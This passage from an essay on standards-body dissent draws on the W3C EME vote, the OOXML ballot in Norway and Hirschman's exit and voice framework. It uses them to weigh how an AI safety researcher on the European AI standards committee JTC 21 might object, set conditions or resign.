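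W3C did not adopt the compromise. Unlike CEN and CENELEC, it works largely in public, and its members can file formal objections that its director has to consider. In July 2017 the director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the objections. The EFF then gathered enough support for the first appeal in W3C's history. Members upheld Berners-Lee's decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

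The EFF resigned after losing the vote, so its resignation couldn't change the result. Resigning also couldn't stop companies from using the technology, since the main browsers and Netflix already were. But in its letter, the EFF told the public what it had proposed and how the members had voted, which made clear that its membership didn't mean it approved.

In the dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, a national body overruled its own experts. The format failed its first ISO/IEC ballot in September 2007. Norway was among the countries that voted against it, and national bodies submitted about 3,500 comments. They had until March 2008 to change their votes. At a Norwegian committee meeting before that deadline, 19 of the 24 members present opposed approval, according to people who attended. Standards Norway, the national body, changed its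 vote to "yes" anyway.

OOXML passed with 24 of the 32 participating countries in favour. It would have passed without Norway's vote, because 23 of 32 is still more than two-thirds. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August and published the standard in November. In the autumn, 13 of the Norwegian committee's 23 members resigned, complaining that Standards Norway had given more weight to 37 identical letters from Microsoft's partners than to its own committee.

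None of these disputes concerned AI safety researchers. Still, the votes show how much a dissenter depends on the rules:

| Dispute | Last vote on the text | Share in favour, without abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Speck | 14 to 8 | 64% | Cancelled, though other ISO standards later used the ciphers |
| EME | 108 to 57 | 65% | Published, and the EFF resigned |
| OOXML | 24 to 8 | 75% | Published, and 13 Norwegian experts resigned |

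EME had almost the same share of support as Simon and Speck. It survived because W3C required only a majority, while the cryptographers' committee required two-thirds. CEN's rules are closer to W3C's. A text backed by 64% of countries would pass CEN's 55% test, and opponents could block it only if they included enough large countries.

### Voice, exit and the official dissenter

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman distinguished between two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or complain from within in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty makes them stay longer and complain more before they leave. Voice is more effective when the organisation fears that its critics will leave, but critics lose most of their voice once they do. The EFF, for example, had less influence over W3C after it resigned.

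Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose decisions affect outsiders too. A researcher who left JTC 21 would still live in a country where employers use software that follows its standards. She may therefore stay because she fears the standards will be even worse without her, and the worse they get, the more convincing this reason will seem.

Hirschman thought this reasoning could trap people. His example was the Vietnam War, when some senior American officials opposed the escalation but did not resign. President Johnson's administration let them speak, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became its recognised dissenter. His colleagues knew in advance what he would say, so they could discount it and still tell themselves they had heard the other side. Hirschman believed that such a role takes away much of a dissenter's power, especially if everyone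 knows he won't leave.

Something similar happened when W3C published EME. Its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, acknowledged that critics were dissatisfied but wrote that W3C had taken the appropriate time for a respectful debate. He was probably sincere, and the debate had been long. But the EFF had supplied much of it, and Jaffe was now using it to defend a decision the EFF thought was wrong. A researcher who objects to every weak clause in JTC 21 could help a standards official in the same way, even if the committee accepts none of her objections.

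### Does public dissent cancel the credibility?

If the public learns that a safety researcher helped write a standard but considers it unsafe, her participation should make the standard less credible. Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. The effect probably depends on how many of the people who hear about her participation also hear about her objection.

In an invented example, a company tells 1,000 buyers that independent researchers helped write its standard, which raises each buyer's trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If 100 of them also read that one of the researchers objected, and this lowers their trust by 30 points, average trust still rises by 7 points. Her objection would have to reach a third of the buyers to cancel the effect. The company can keep repeating its claim in every brochure for years after a newspaper has reported her criticism once.

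Dissent works better when it is addressed to a small audience that makes decisions. A few Commission officials will read the standard before the Commission cites it, and a researcher can send her analysis to all of them. The national delegates who voted in the dispute over Simon and Speck were a similar audience, and they could follow the technical argument.

The objection also has to be clear. Metzinger criticised the ethics guidelines he had helped to write, but in the same article he called them the best in the world, so both supporters and critics could quote him. A researcher may reasonably think that a standard is better than nothing but too weak for a presumption of conformity. If she says so, though, a company can quote only the first half. She would do better to name the clause she objects to and say what a company could still do while following it.

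Resigning sends a simpler message, but it often comes too late. The Norwegian experts left about six months after the vote they objected to, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the code of practice after the deadline for written comments. People who leave after a decision can still damage its reputation, but they can no longer bargain over it.

### Terms to set before joining

A researcher has the most freedom to set terms before she joins, when she has no confidential information and nobody can accuse her of being a bad loser. JTC 21 doesn't have to accept any terms, so most of her terms are public promises about what she will do.

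A member could publish her minimum requirements, for example that a standard for hiring software must require independent testing and specify a method for measuring error rates. When the enquiry draft goes on sale, anyone can compare it with her list, and she doesn't have to reveal anything about the meetings. But other members will then know the least they need to offer her. They may also trust her less, because she seems to have made up her mind before hearing their evidence. She can reduce this distrust by keeping the list short and saying what evidence would change it.

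The stakeholder organisations asked CEN and CENELEC to keep standards out of fundamental rights, and they stayed in JTC 21 although the two bodies had not acted on the proposal. Staying may have been the right choice for consumers and workers, but other members learn from such cases that they can ignore a demand without consequence.

JTC 21's rules don't give individuals the right to have a minority position recorded, though such a right would be valuable. The researcher might get a substitute from whoever appoints her. If she joins through ANEC or ETUC, the organisation could agree in advance to consider submitting an unfavourable Opinion when a draft falls short of her minimum, and to publish any Opinion it submits. If she joins through a national committee, she could ask it to record her reasons when it votes against her advice. Colleagues may become more guarded with someone who is preparing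 a dissent. If she dissents on every draft, they will come to expect her objections and discount them, as Johnson's colleagues did with Ball's.

Disclosing her funding is the option with the smallest downside for her. The code of conduct protects other members' affiliations, but she is free to reveal her own, including any grants, consulting fees and shares in AI companies. Outsiders could then judge her independence without relying on the committee's broad categories. Disclosure would barely reduce her influence in the meetings. Outsiders might trust her less if her money comes from a company or from a campaign with a known position, but they would have a good reason to take this into account.

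The most demanding term a committee member can set for her participation is a stated condition for leaving. She might announce that she will resign if the draft that goes to enquiry doesn't require independent testing. If researchers generally kept such promises, buyers could take a researcher's continued presence as some evidence that the text met her condition. The promise would also give her some bargaining power if the committee values her work or reputation.

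But this condition could leave her with no influence when the standard most needs improving. A company that wants her gone could even oppose the testing clause to force her out. And if the draft doesn't meet her condition and she stays, her presence will look like approval, and nobody will believe her next threat. The condition should therefore concern a requirement she would give up her seat for, and it should take effect before the national bodies vote, while they can still act on her reasons for leaving.
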